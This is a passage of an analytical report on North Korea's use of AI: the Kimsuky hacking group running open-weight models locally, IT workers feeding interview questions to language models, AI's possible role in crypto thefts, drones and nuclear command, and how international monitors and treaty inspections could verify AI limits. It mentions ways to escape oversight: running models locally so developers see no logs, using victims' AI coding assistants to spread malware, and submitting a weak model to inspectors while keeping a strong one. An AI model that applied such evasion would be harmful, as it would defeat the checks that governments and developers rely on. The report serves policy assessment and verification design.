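That is about 70% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But a rental of this size would be well above the threshold in the US licence rule of November 2026, and North Korea would have to pay with money that investigators are tracing. There is no public evidence that it has tried. It would also gain little, since it can download better models than Llama 3.1 405B for free.

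### Kimsuky's local models

Kimsuky, a hacking group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, steals information from diplomats, academics and security researchers, usually by sending them convincing documents that hide malware. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians published an analysis of logs from servers that it links to the group. The hackers had used the servers to control and test their malware, store stolen data and study AI.

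Genians found Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running open-weight models on one's own machine. Ollama had been run, not just downloaded, because the pair of key files it creates when it first starts was present. GPT4All had created the database for its document search, so somebody had set up that feature too.

Document search software finds passages in a collection of files that are relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which can use them to answer without further training. If Kimsuky had stolen 100,000 emails from a foreign ministry, its analysts could ask which ones discuss a planned summit, then read 50 instead of all of them. Genians also found speech recognition software, which could make recorded calls searchable in the same way. The logs don't show which documents the group had loaded, so its use of document search on stolen files is an inference.

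Genians found no sign that the group had trained its own model. The logs contained no large training datasets or files that training would have produced, but they included Korean-language tutorials on adding existing models to other programs. Genians concludes that the group was still learning how to build AI into its attacks.

Because the models ran locally, the companies that made them had no logs to search and no account to close. Outsiders learned of this case only because the hackers left traces on machines that Genians could study.

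The same logs show that Kimsuky still uses commercial services. An operator typed a question in Korean about a Microsoft security program, translated it with Google and pasted the English into ChatGPT. The group also used Cursor, a commercial AI tool for programmers. Model companies can therefore still see some of its work, though perhaps only the less sensitive part.

An assessor shouldn't assume that Kimsuky runs the strongest open models locally. Genians identifies the programs but not the models. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, takes about 4 gigabytes of memory and will run on a good laptop. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the size Z.ai plans for GLM-5.5, needs about 3,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, which would take 22 H200s. CAISI's scores for large Chinese models therefore describe what Kimsuky could do with a server room, but it may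 have only office computers.

All this depends on evidence from one company, Genians. The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* notes that nobody has independently verified it, and Genians ends its analysis by recommending its own security product. The case for a North Korean operator is still fairly strong. Whoever typed the messages used northern spellings and kept them even after deleting and retyping the words. A forger would have had to do this consistently on a machine that no outsider might ever examine.

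The Next Web goes further than Genians by describing the group as automating its phishing and malware and avoiding commercial chatbots. Genians describes a group that is still learning and uses ChatGPT.

### Workers with false identities

The IT workers whom North Korea places in foreign companies need a believable identity, good English and enough time to do several jobs at once, and AI helps with all three. According to 38 North, investigators have often seen workers copy the live subtitles of a job interview into a language model to get an answer to each question. Others change their voices, sometimes to sound female, or use software to remove background noise. Earlier workers mostly did without deepfakes, which came into wider use from the third quarter of 2025.

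In one case, a worker used a language model in this way during an interview with an AI company, arranged through a recruiter in Florida. About 20 other companies expressed interest in the same worker that day, all for jobs in AI development. The source is an investigator's unpublished analysis, so readers can't check how typical the case is.

Microsoft has suspended 3,000 consumer email accounts that North Korean IT workers created, which gives some idea of the scale, although one worker may hold many accounts. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how AI lets the workers keep up false identities cheaply and for long periods. When it appeared in March, Microsoft had seen hackers in general experimenting with AI agents, but not using them at scale. By October, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) reported that North Korean groups were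 expanding their use of AI, some much more than others.

The case that AI makes a difference is strongest for North Korea's remote IT workers, because AI can supply the fluent English that some of them lack in interviews. But these workers found jobs for years before language models existed, and nobody has published how many applications it took them to get hired before and after. A UN panel estimated in 2024 that they earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. Even if AI doubled the higher figure, the extra $600 million would be less than half of the roughly $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from Bybit in February 2025.

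The greater danger may be the workers' access to their employers' systems. 38 North reports that some have permission from their superiors to steal their employers' intellectual property. A worker inside a frontier lab might try to copy a model's weights, but the file would be very large and Pyongyang lacks the chips to use it well. Training methods or passwords would be easier to take. Some workers may also turn to hacking. In *Inside Lazarus*, Hutchins (2026) suspects that the members of a group that steals cryptocurrency from software developers started out as fraudulent IT workers.

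### How much of the theft AI caused

The $2 billion in cryptocurrency that ODNI estimates North Korea stole in 2025 already looks small. In September 2026 hackers took $351.6 million from the exchange Bitget, whose head said they were probably working for North Korea. Reddy's *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (2026) called it the year's largest theft to that point. The Binance theft five weeks later was 18 times as large. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) reports that the FBI traced it to the group TraderTraitor, which it also blames for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

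Constantin (2026) does not establish that AI explains the increase. The headline, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, presents the use of AI as fact, but the article reports only that security experts believe the hackers may use it to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees, and says that nobody has confirmed this. Investigators think the attackers got in through a software engineer's laptop and from there reached the systems that process withdrawals. North Korean hackers have used that approach for years, often by offering an engineer a fake job interview.

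Comparing yearly totals won't settle the question, because a single theft can dominate a year. Without the Bybit theft, the total for 2025 falls from $2 billion to about $500 million. The amount stolen also depends heavily on how much money the victim's systems release, which has nothing to do with the attacker's software.

A better approach is to estimate how much AI raises the number of successful thefts. If AI multiplies that number by k and leaves the average amount stolen per theft unchanged, its share of the expected loss is 1 − 1/k.

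| AI multiplies successful thefts by | AI's share | Of $2 billion in 2025 | Of $6.3 billion from Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | $180 million | $570 million |
| 1.5 | 33% | $670 million | $2.1 billion |
| 2 | 50% | $1 billion | $3.2 billion |

The first row probably fits 2025 best. The Bybit theft made up three quarters of that year's total and happened months before deepfakes became common among North Korean IT workers. 38 North itself points out that North Korean hackers had succeeded without relying heavily on AI. For Binance, any of the rows could be right. The amounts in the last column are averages over many possible outcomes, since AI either made the difference in that one theft or didn't.

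Some newer evidence supports a higher multiplier. In November Google reported that a suspected North Korean group had broken into several cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) describes how the group used AI to deceive its victims and then used the victims' own AI coding assistants to spread malware. The hackers couldn't have used this method a few years earlier, when hardly any company had such assistants. But the method depends on the victim's AI at least as much as on the attacker's.

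Other evidence points the other way. In April the analysis firm TRM Labs described attacks that involved weeks of manipulation and face-to-face meetings with the targets. AI may have helped to prepare for those meetings, but a person had to attend them. Microsoft also finds that hackers use AI to speed up their work while people still choose the targets. Thieves everywhere can use the same models, yet groups linked to North Korea accounted for about 76% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in the first four months of 2026. Two attacks caused much of that damage, so the exact share means little, but its size suggests that North Korea has something other thieves lack, such as trained, government-backed teams.

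After Binance, the hackers may no longer lack ways to break in, and they have more stolen money to launder than ever before. TRM Labs' Ari Redbord expects them to split it up and move it through smaller exchanges over several months, while the FBI asks companies to block the transactions. AI that could run thousands of small transfers without attracting attention might now be more useful to Pyongyang than AI that writes better emails. An assessor should watch for it, though no public report describes it yet.

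### Drones and speeches

Kim Jong Un has talked about military AI increasingly often. In March 2025 state media reported that he had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI and wanted unmanned equipment and AI to be the top priority in modernising the armed forces. He repeated the message at another drone test that September, and the ruling party's congress in 2026 set a policy line on AI for each of the armed services. At the October exhibition he demanded "absolute superiority" in drone technology. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) lists attack drones, multipurpose drones, cruise missiles and rocket launchers in the accompanying demonstration.

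These statements are good evidence of what Kim wants his engineers to work on. They say much less about what the engineers have built.

| Subject | What North Korea claims | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drones, March 2025 | They used AI | Pictures show hits, but not whether a pilot steered |
| Party congress, 2026 | AI will strengthen each service | The policy exists |
| Launches, 29 October 2026 | Drones, missiles and 600 mm rockets | South Korea detected about ten short-range ballistic missiles |
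| Drone exhibition, October 2026 | Recent advances in unmanned aircraft | The state held its first exhibition devoted to drones |

North Korea admitted no independent journalists to the exhibition. ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026) reports that nobody can verify the official photographs and that Kim did not specify the steps he announced to expand drone technology. Reddy's *Kim Jong Un calls for ‘absolute superiority’ in drones* (2026) reports that some of the aircraft were older models. North Korea also had reasons to make an impression that week. Tension was high after mines at the border wounded three South Korean soldiers, and the recent weapons tests may have been an attempt to gain leverage before talks with Donald Trump. The pictures, like other boasts on state media, should therefore hardly change the estimate.

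The war in Ukraine is a better reason to take North Korean drones seriously. Experts think the troops Kim sent to Russia, who fought beside an army that mass-produces cheap drones, have learned a good deal about drone warfare. North Korea could also obtain the free software and the small Nvidia computer that Russia's V2U drone reportedly uses. Its universities have already worked on recognising and tracking objects, which is most of what the software has to do.

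This makes it plausible that North Korea could build a simple autonomous drone, but doesn't show that it has, and the US Army doubted Kim's announcements in 2025. Russia's experience also suggests that North Korea would probably start by producing large numbers of piloted drones, then add software that follows a target a person has chosen, and only later let drones choose their own targets. A factory turning out thousands of drones would be evidence of the first step only.

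### AI in nuclear command

38 North expects North Korea to experiment with AI-based command structures for its strategic forces. It gives no evidence that such work has begun, but North Korea has a stronger motive for it than most nuclear states. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leaders in a war. In response, North Korea passed a law in 2022 that requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. Software that detected such an attack and released the weapons would make North Korea's threat to retaliate more believable.

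The law doesn't require software, however. "Automatic" may only mean that officers have orders to fire if they lose contact with Pyongyang. The same law gives Kim sole command of the weapons, and a ruler so concerned with control has good reason to distrust a machine that could fire without him. North Korea also has few satellites and few other ways to detect an attack early, so a warning program would have poor data and raise false alarms.

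A less dramatic use of AI, in planning software, is more likely. State media said in 2024 that units with 600 mm rocket launchers had practised under a nuclear command system called "nuclear trigger". Planning software could help such units choose firing positions and match weapons to targets, and the simulated artillery battles of 2022 suggest work of this kind. Such software would still be dangerous if it persuaded commanders that they could fire first and survive. As with Russia, an assessor should record the role of AI in the decision to launch as "unknown".

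### AI and surveillance at home

North Koreans may feel the effects of AI before foreigners do. Hyuk Kim found a flyer from the Yalu River Technology Development Company advertising security cameras that use deep neural networks. The flyer doesn't include sales figures. A country short of electricity can use such cameras to watch a few streets in the capital more easily than a whole province. Informers already report on their neighbours, so AI may add less to surveillance there than in a country where the police had left people alone.

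### Six judgements

The probability terms and the end date, December 2027, are the same as for Russia.

| Judgement | Confidence | Indicator that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| There is almost no chance (1–5%) that North Korea will train a model that matches the best open-weight ones. | Moderate. Sanctions, research papers and Kimsuky's logs agree, but outsiders would see little of any computing it rented. | Investigators trace stolen money to the rental of 1,000 or more advanced chips. |
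| Kimsuky very likely (80–95%) runs open-weight models on its own machines. | Moderate. Only Genians has published the logs, but the software is free and easy to use. | A second firm examines the logs and attributes them to somebody else. |
| AI very likely (80–95%) helps North Korean IT workers get more foreign jobs than they otherwise would. | Moderate. Investigators have watched them use it, but nobody has published hiring rates. | Employers that block AI in interviews hire as many of these workers as before. |
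| AI is unlikely (20–45%) to account for more than a quarter of the cryptocurrency North Korea steals. | Low. Nobody has confirmed that AI played a part in the largest theft. | Investigators find that AI completed a step at Binance that the hackers could not have managed without it. |
| There is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that North Korean units will have drones that choose their own targets. | Low. The parts are cheap, but the only direct evidence is from state media. | A foreign laboratory examines a recent North Korean attack drone. |
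| North Korea is very unlikely (5–20%) to steal a closed frontier model's weights and put them to use. | Low. Its hackers are skilled, but a victim might not notice or admit the theft. | A frontier lab finds a North Korean worker among staff with access to weights. |

### How the profile differs from Russia's

North Korea gets most of its advantage from AI through crime, whereas Russia gets most of its advantage on the battlefield. Engineers can take apart Russian drones that come down in Ukraine, so an assessor can test some of Moscow's claims about them. Nobody outside North Korea has published a comparable study of its new drones. The best evidence on North Korea's AI comes from security firms, employers and cryptocurrency exchanges, which mainly see the operations that target them or their customers.

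The two states also lack different things. Russia has a domestic AI industry and a large army to supply, but too few chips and engineers to build a frontier model. North Korea has almost no industry to supply, but it has had a great deal of money since October. At the exchange rate used for the Russian censorship budget, the Binance theft was worth about 19 times Russia's market for AI software in 2025. North Korea will still struggle to turn that money into chips while sanctions hold and investigators trace the stolen cryptocurrency.

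Export controls therefore affect the two countries differently. Russia has the industry and people to attempt training large models, but the controls keep it from doing so. The controls also limit which models North Korea can run, but stealing from a cryptocurrency exchange may only require a model small enough to run on a laptop. An exchange could do more to reduce that risk by separating its engineers' computers from the systems that release customers' money. This would work just as well if AI turned out to have played no part in the thefts.

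## Sharing and checking assessments between countries

Most of the evidence on Russia's autonomous drones comes from Ukraine, and most of the evidence on North Korea's thefts comes from American agencies and a handful of security firms. A government in Brazil or Indonesia, with little intelligence capacity and no dispute with Moscow or Pyongyang, has to decide how far to believe these sources. An assessment would be more credible if people from several countries had seen the evidence and been free to change the conclusion. Having eleven governments sign a draft written by one agency would add much less credibility. The most credible assessment would come from an investigation that the accused state had agreed to, but states rarely agree to one.

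### Who may look and whom they may name

Governments have five main ways to produce or check an assessment together.

| Form | Who sits on it | What it may see | Whom it may name | Secret sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence shared among allies | Agencies of governments that trust one another | Whatever each partner passes on | Anyone, mostly in classified papers | The service that collected a report decides who else may read it |
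| Joint technical testing | Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI | Published models, and closed ones if the developer agrees | A model and its developer | Hardly any, though some test questions stay private |
| Sanctions monitoring body | Experts whom the UN appoints, or participating governments | Members' intelligence, company records, public sources | People, companies, banks and states | The report prints the claim but not which state supplied it |
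| Scientific panel | Researchers | Mainly published research | Models and companies, seldom a government's programme | None |
| Inspection under a treaty | Staff of an international agency | Declared sites, and others under agreed rules | A state that breaks the treaty | Members pass on tips, which inspectors try to check on site |

Allies share the most sensitive evidence, but a partner often can't check it. Curveball, the source who made up the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, spoke to German intelligence, and the CIA could not question him directly until 2004, a year after the invasion. Two governments can therefore endorse a judgement that rests on one source. Joint testing avoids this problem because each side can run the model itself, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. However, their report could name the model's developer but not its users.

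### The UN Panel and the team that replaced it

The UN Security Council set up a Panel of Experts in 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, to report on how well states were applying its sanctions. The Panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. In its last years, its eight members included one from China and one from Russia, and it monitored resolutions that both countries had voted for. A country that distrusted Washington therefore had less reason to dismiss its findings. But involving China and Russia also created a risk of interference. In 2018 the American ambassador to the UN accused Russia of pressing the Panel to remove evidence of Russian violations from a report.

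In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, and China abstained. Russia complained that the Panel was biased and that the sanctions had no end date. According to MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), Russia cast the veto because the Panel had begun to investigate the North Korean weapons Russia had been buying since autumn 2023. Russia's opponents wrote that account, but the timing supports it, since the Panel's last report covered those purchases. If a monitoring body needs the Council's consent to continue, a permanent member under investigation can use its veto to end the body's work.

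Eleven states founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to continue the Panel's work. They are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Russia can't veto the team, but the team has no UN mandate. It has published three reports, on arms transfers, cyber activity and workers abroad.

The second report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), matters most for AI and covers January 2024 to September 2025. It estimates that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The 2024 figure includes only thefts that members could attribute with high certainty, so the true total may be higher. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring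 report* (2026) reports that an American update in January added $400 million, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion. ODNI gives the same figure for 2025, but it is also part of the US government, so its figure isn't independent confirmation.

The MSMT report runs to more than 130 pages but has only one paragraph specifically on AI tools. According to MSMT, North Korean hackers use chatbots to write more convincing messages and to develop malware. Two groups, CryptoCore and TraderTraitor, have obtained ChatGPT accounts, and TraderTraitor, the group behind the Bybit theft, also acquired accounts for the Chinese service DeepSeek in 2025. Elsewhere the report describes websites that generate faces of people who don't exist and job applicants who used ChatGPT to create false identities. Files that hackers accidentally exposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code, included false CVs and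 sample answers to interview questions.

An account proves that TraderTraitor wanted access to DeepSeek, but it doesn't show what the group asked or whether the answers helped it steal more. If the group also ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own machines, as Kimsuky does with other open-weight models, the team wouldn't have seen it. No UN resolution bans AI itself, so the team covers it only when North Koreans use it for something the resolutions ban. Nobody could set up an equivalent body for Russia, because Russia can veto any UN sanctions against itself.

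### Anonymous sources and the question of standing

38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the cyber report one of the most comprehensive overviews of its subject. Companies such as Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, contributed evidence under their own names. But hundreds of footnotes cite only "MSMT Participating State information" or an unnamed company. One such footnote is the source for the claim that North Korea's cyber force is nearly as sophisticated as China's and Russia's, and a reader can't tell whether one government believes this or all eleven do. The team could keep its sources secret but label the members State A, State B and so on, so that readers could see whether two claims came from the same state.

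MSMT's arms report prints two estimates of how many shells and rockets Russian ships carried from North Korea, without reconciling them. One unnamed member estimated up to 9 million between January and mid-December 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group that used public information, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million over a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025, though it may have counted fewer types of ammunition. An outsider has reason to prefer the lower estimate, because other researchers can repeat the centre's work.

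The team also uses "high confidence" too broadly. American analysts attach a confidence level to each major judgement, whereas the team gives one to a whole report. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) expresses high confidence in its assertions and puts the number of North Korean workers abroad at between 35,600 and 101,280. The evidence may well justify high confidence that tens of thousands work abroad, but it doesn't establish how many.

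The same report also improves on the earlier ones by giving countries a chance to reply before publication. The team notified 35 countries that it had found North Korean workers on their territory, and included answers that contained new information. The report also states that North Koreans build military drones in Russian factories, including at Alabuga in Tatarstan. This is better evidence than any exhibition that North Korea is learning to make drones, though assembling a drone doesn't teach a worker to write its targeting software.

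Hou (2026), in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, reports that North Korea called the MSMT an American-backed body that interferes unlawfully in its economic relations. North Korea would say this about any monitor, but neutral governments could raise a more serious objection: every member is an ally or close partner of the United States, and the team chooses its own subjects. Nobody on it has an interest in defending China or Russia, or in asking whether a member has broken the same rules.

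The team can reply that the resolutions still bind every UN member and that the team itself creates no new obligations. Its lack of standing also does not affect whether a bank account number it reports is correct. VOA's *Protecting the US from DPRK Cyber Crimes*, an editorial from the US government's broadcaster, describes a US official briefing UN members on the cyber report, so other governments have at least heard the findings.

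Standing matters more when someone has to act on the evidence. MSMT names at least fifteen Chinese banks that North Koreans used to launder money, and says that its members had given China most of MSMT's information about activity there in 2024. One member supplied the passport details, addresses and bank accounts of a North Korean banker in Shenyang, but he was still working there in early 2025. The payments company Payoneer, however, closed the accounts listed in the report. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the eleven states and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions over cyber activity and workers abroad. The findings thus persuade governments and companies that were already willing to cooperate.

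AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) describes a study by a Seoul human rights group and the British research group Data Desk, which found that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered in the absence of UN oversight. The team had existed for more than a year by then, so it had not deterred the trade. But the loss of the Panel may not explain the recovery, because China and Russia could have relaxed enforcement anyway.

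### Scientific panels and their limits

A government that distrusts the eleven might turn to a scientific assessment instead. The best-known is the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and its advisory panel includes nominees from about 30 countries and several international organisations. It covers general-purpose AI, one capability, risk or safeguard at a time. It mentions particular countries where the underlying research does, such as in examples of misuse, but it doesn't estimate what any government's armed forces or intelligence services can do.

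The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research each year. Its founding resolution limits it to the non-military domain, so it cannot cover much of what an assessor would want to know about Russia.

These limits probably make the panels possible. Few governments would support a panel that assessed their armies, and its scientists would have little published research to work from. But if neither panel mentions Russian attack drones, readers can wrongly conclude that the drones are harmless. The panels are more useful for establishing what the technology can do, such as how much open-weight models help an attacker. A Brazilian official could accept a scientific panel's findings on that question and argue with the Americans only about who is using the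 models and why.

### What inspectors could detect

A treaty could give outsiders the access that the monitoring team and the scientific panels lack. No treaty limits the models a state may train, so researchers can only propose how one might work. Scher and Thiergart examine how countries could locate each other's AI chips, show that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and prove that a model they submit for testing is the one they use. Scher lists 28 measures to enforce a ban on frontier research and ranks them by roughly weighing their benefits against their drawbacks.

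| Measure | What it could detect | How feasible it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared location | Inspectors could start counting at once if admitted; chips that prove their own location need better protection against tampering | Chips that never entered the registry |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips and large training runs | Counting is ready; most ways of checking what chips compute need years of research | Undeclared sites |
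| National technical means, such as satellites and intercepted messages | Construction, recruitment, chip rentals | Well established | Small groups of chips |
| Interviews | Banned work by known researchers | Easy to introduce; chemical weapons inspectors already have this right | Frightened or coached witnesses |
| Whistleblower channels | The existence and purpose of a secret project | Easy to introduce; Scher's first choice against secret projects | States that can punish an informant's family |

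Scher ranks traditional measures highest against secret projects, with whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence gathering, interviews and international search warrants. Satellites alone can miss quite large data centres, but an engineer who works in one knows where it is and what it is for.

The number of people in a project makes a great difference. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of telling an outsider, independently of the others. In a training project with 200 staff, the chance that at least one talks within a year is

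1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

For a hacking unit of 30, it is 26%. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He also proposes asylum for an informant's family. This might persuade a Russian engineer who can travel, but North Korea keeps many of its workers' relatives at home, where no foreign government can protect them.

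A state could also deceive inspectors by submitting a weak model for testing and keeping a strong one in use. Scher and Thiergart propose running the test inside a sealed part of a chip that can confirm which code and weights it is using. They doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government.

They still conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even soon, if there is strong political will and the monitored state takes some part. North Korea offers neither, and nuclear inspectors have not worked there since 2009. Even states that accept strict rules may be reluctant to use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has done so.

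Verification could also be harmful. Scher warns that governments could misuse some measures for repression. A treaty that required Russia to monitor its AI researchers' computers, for example, would give the FSB an internationally approved reason to read their messages.

### Plutonium, chips and weights

Nuclear inspectors can detect cheating because bombs need scarce materials that leave traces. North Korea had declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tested in 1992 indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency's governing board saw American satellite pictures of what looked like hidden waste sites. Inspectors asked to visit the sites, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors couldn't force their way in, but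 one country's secret pictures had given an international body grounds to question North Korea openly.

They can do this because nuclear material obeys a simple account:

opening stock + production + receipts − shipments − losses = closing stock

If a nuclear material account is short by 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb, someone has to explain where it went. This kind of accounting can't detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the owner's stock unchanged. Even a model with 3 trillion parameters fits on a portable drive, which emits no radiation that a detector could pick up.

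Chips resemble plutonium more closely, because few factories can make the best ones and a chip can't be copied like a file. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. New AI chips would carry a second processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing. National intelligence agencies would look for evasion and report it to the international body, much as they do with nuclear technology.

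Inspectors would test perhaps one finished device in a thousand for tampering. If a state doctored 1,000 devices, the chance that at least one landed in the sample would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

For eight devices, it would be only 0.8%. Eight H100s can run a large model, though they can't train one. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would escape, but argue that the system could still govern the most powerful models. That is a reasonable priority for a treaty between the United States and China, but it doesn't cover most of the activity described in Russia and North Korea.

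### States that use AI without training it

Some proposals for verifying limits on training deliberately permit ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart favour letting a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. A Russian ministry would therefore pass the inspection even if it ran a Chinese model on such a group to plan attacks or read citizens' messages.

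Inspectors could instead check what people ask the models to do. Scher considers automatic filters that would scan every request and answer for banned research. Running a model takes few chips, so the filters would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all chips. A state would also have to let foreigners screen its military staff work, which is hard to imagine even among allies.

Governments can promise restraint without any inspection. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two sides set up no way to check it. An inspector who visited a command post would see an officer at a desk, and would still not know how far that officer relied on software. (The UN talks on autonomous weapons will meet the same difficulty if they reach a text.)

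An agreement among the countries that develop the models could do more. If China and the United States agreed to withhold the weights of models above a certain level, testers could at least tell whether a company had published one. North Korea would have to steal later models or rent access to them. The agreement would not affect the models North Korea has already downloaded, and China would give up much of its companies' influence abroad.

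Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" would not fill this gap. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain wants the G20, which includes Russia but not North Korea, to agree on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors". It does not propose inspecting how armies and intelligence services use AI.

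Countries can still examine what a state's AI leaves behind, as investigators have done with North Korean missiles. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, examined debris from the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January 2024 and identified a North Korean missile from the bolt pattern on its motor, Korean lettering and other features. Three members of the UN Panel went to Ukraine that April, in the last weeks of the Panel's mandate, and also found that the missile was North Korean, according to press reports cited by MSMT. Because the Panel had no stake in Ukraine's case, its finding was more credible.

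A similar team could examine Russian drones. Its engineers would copy the drone's memory in front of Ukrainian officials, record who had handled the wreckage, and publish enough of the code for others to see whether the software chose among targets or followed a stored picture. This would address the main weakness in the evidence from Zaporizhzhia, which is that nearly all of it depends on what Ukrainian officials have shown reporters. The team wouldn't need Russia's permission, and the eleven states could pay for it now, though its findings would be more convincing if it included engineers from India or Brazil.

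This approach works only where a state's AI leaves evidence that outsiders can recover. North Korea tests its drones at home, so foreigners have no wreckage to examine. They can trace its stolen cryptocurrency because public ledgers record every transfer. But the ledgers don't show whether a person or a model wrote the message that deceived the victim. Investigators need the victim's computers and the model companies' logs to establish that. The monitoring team already works with private firms and could ask for both.
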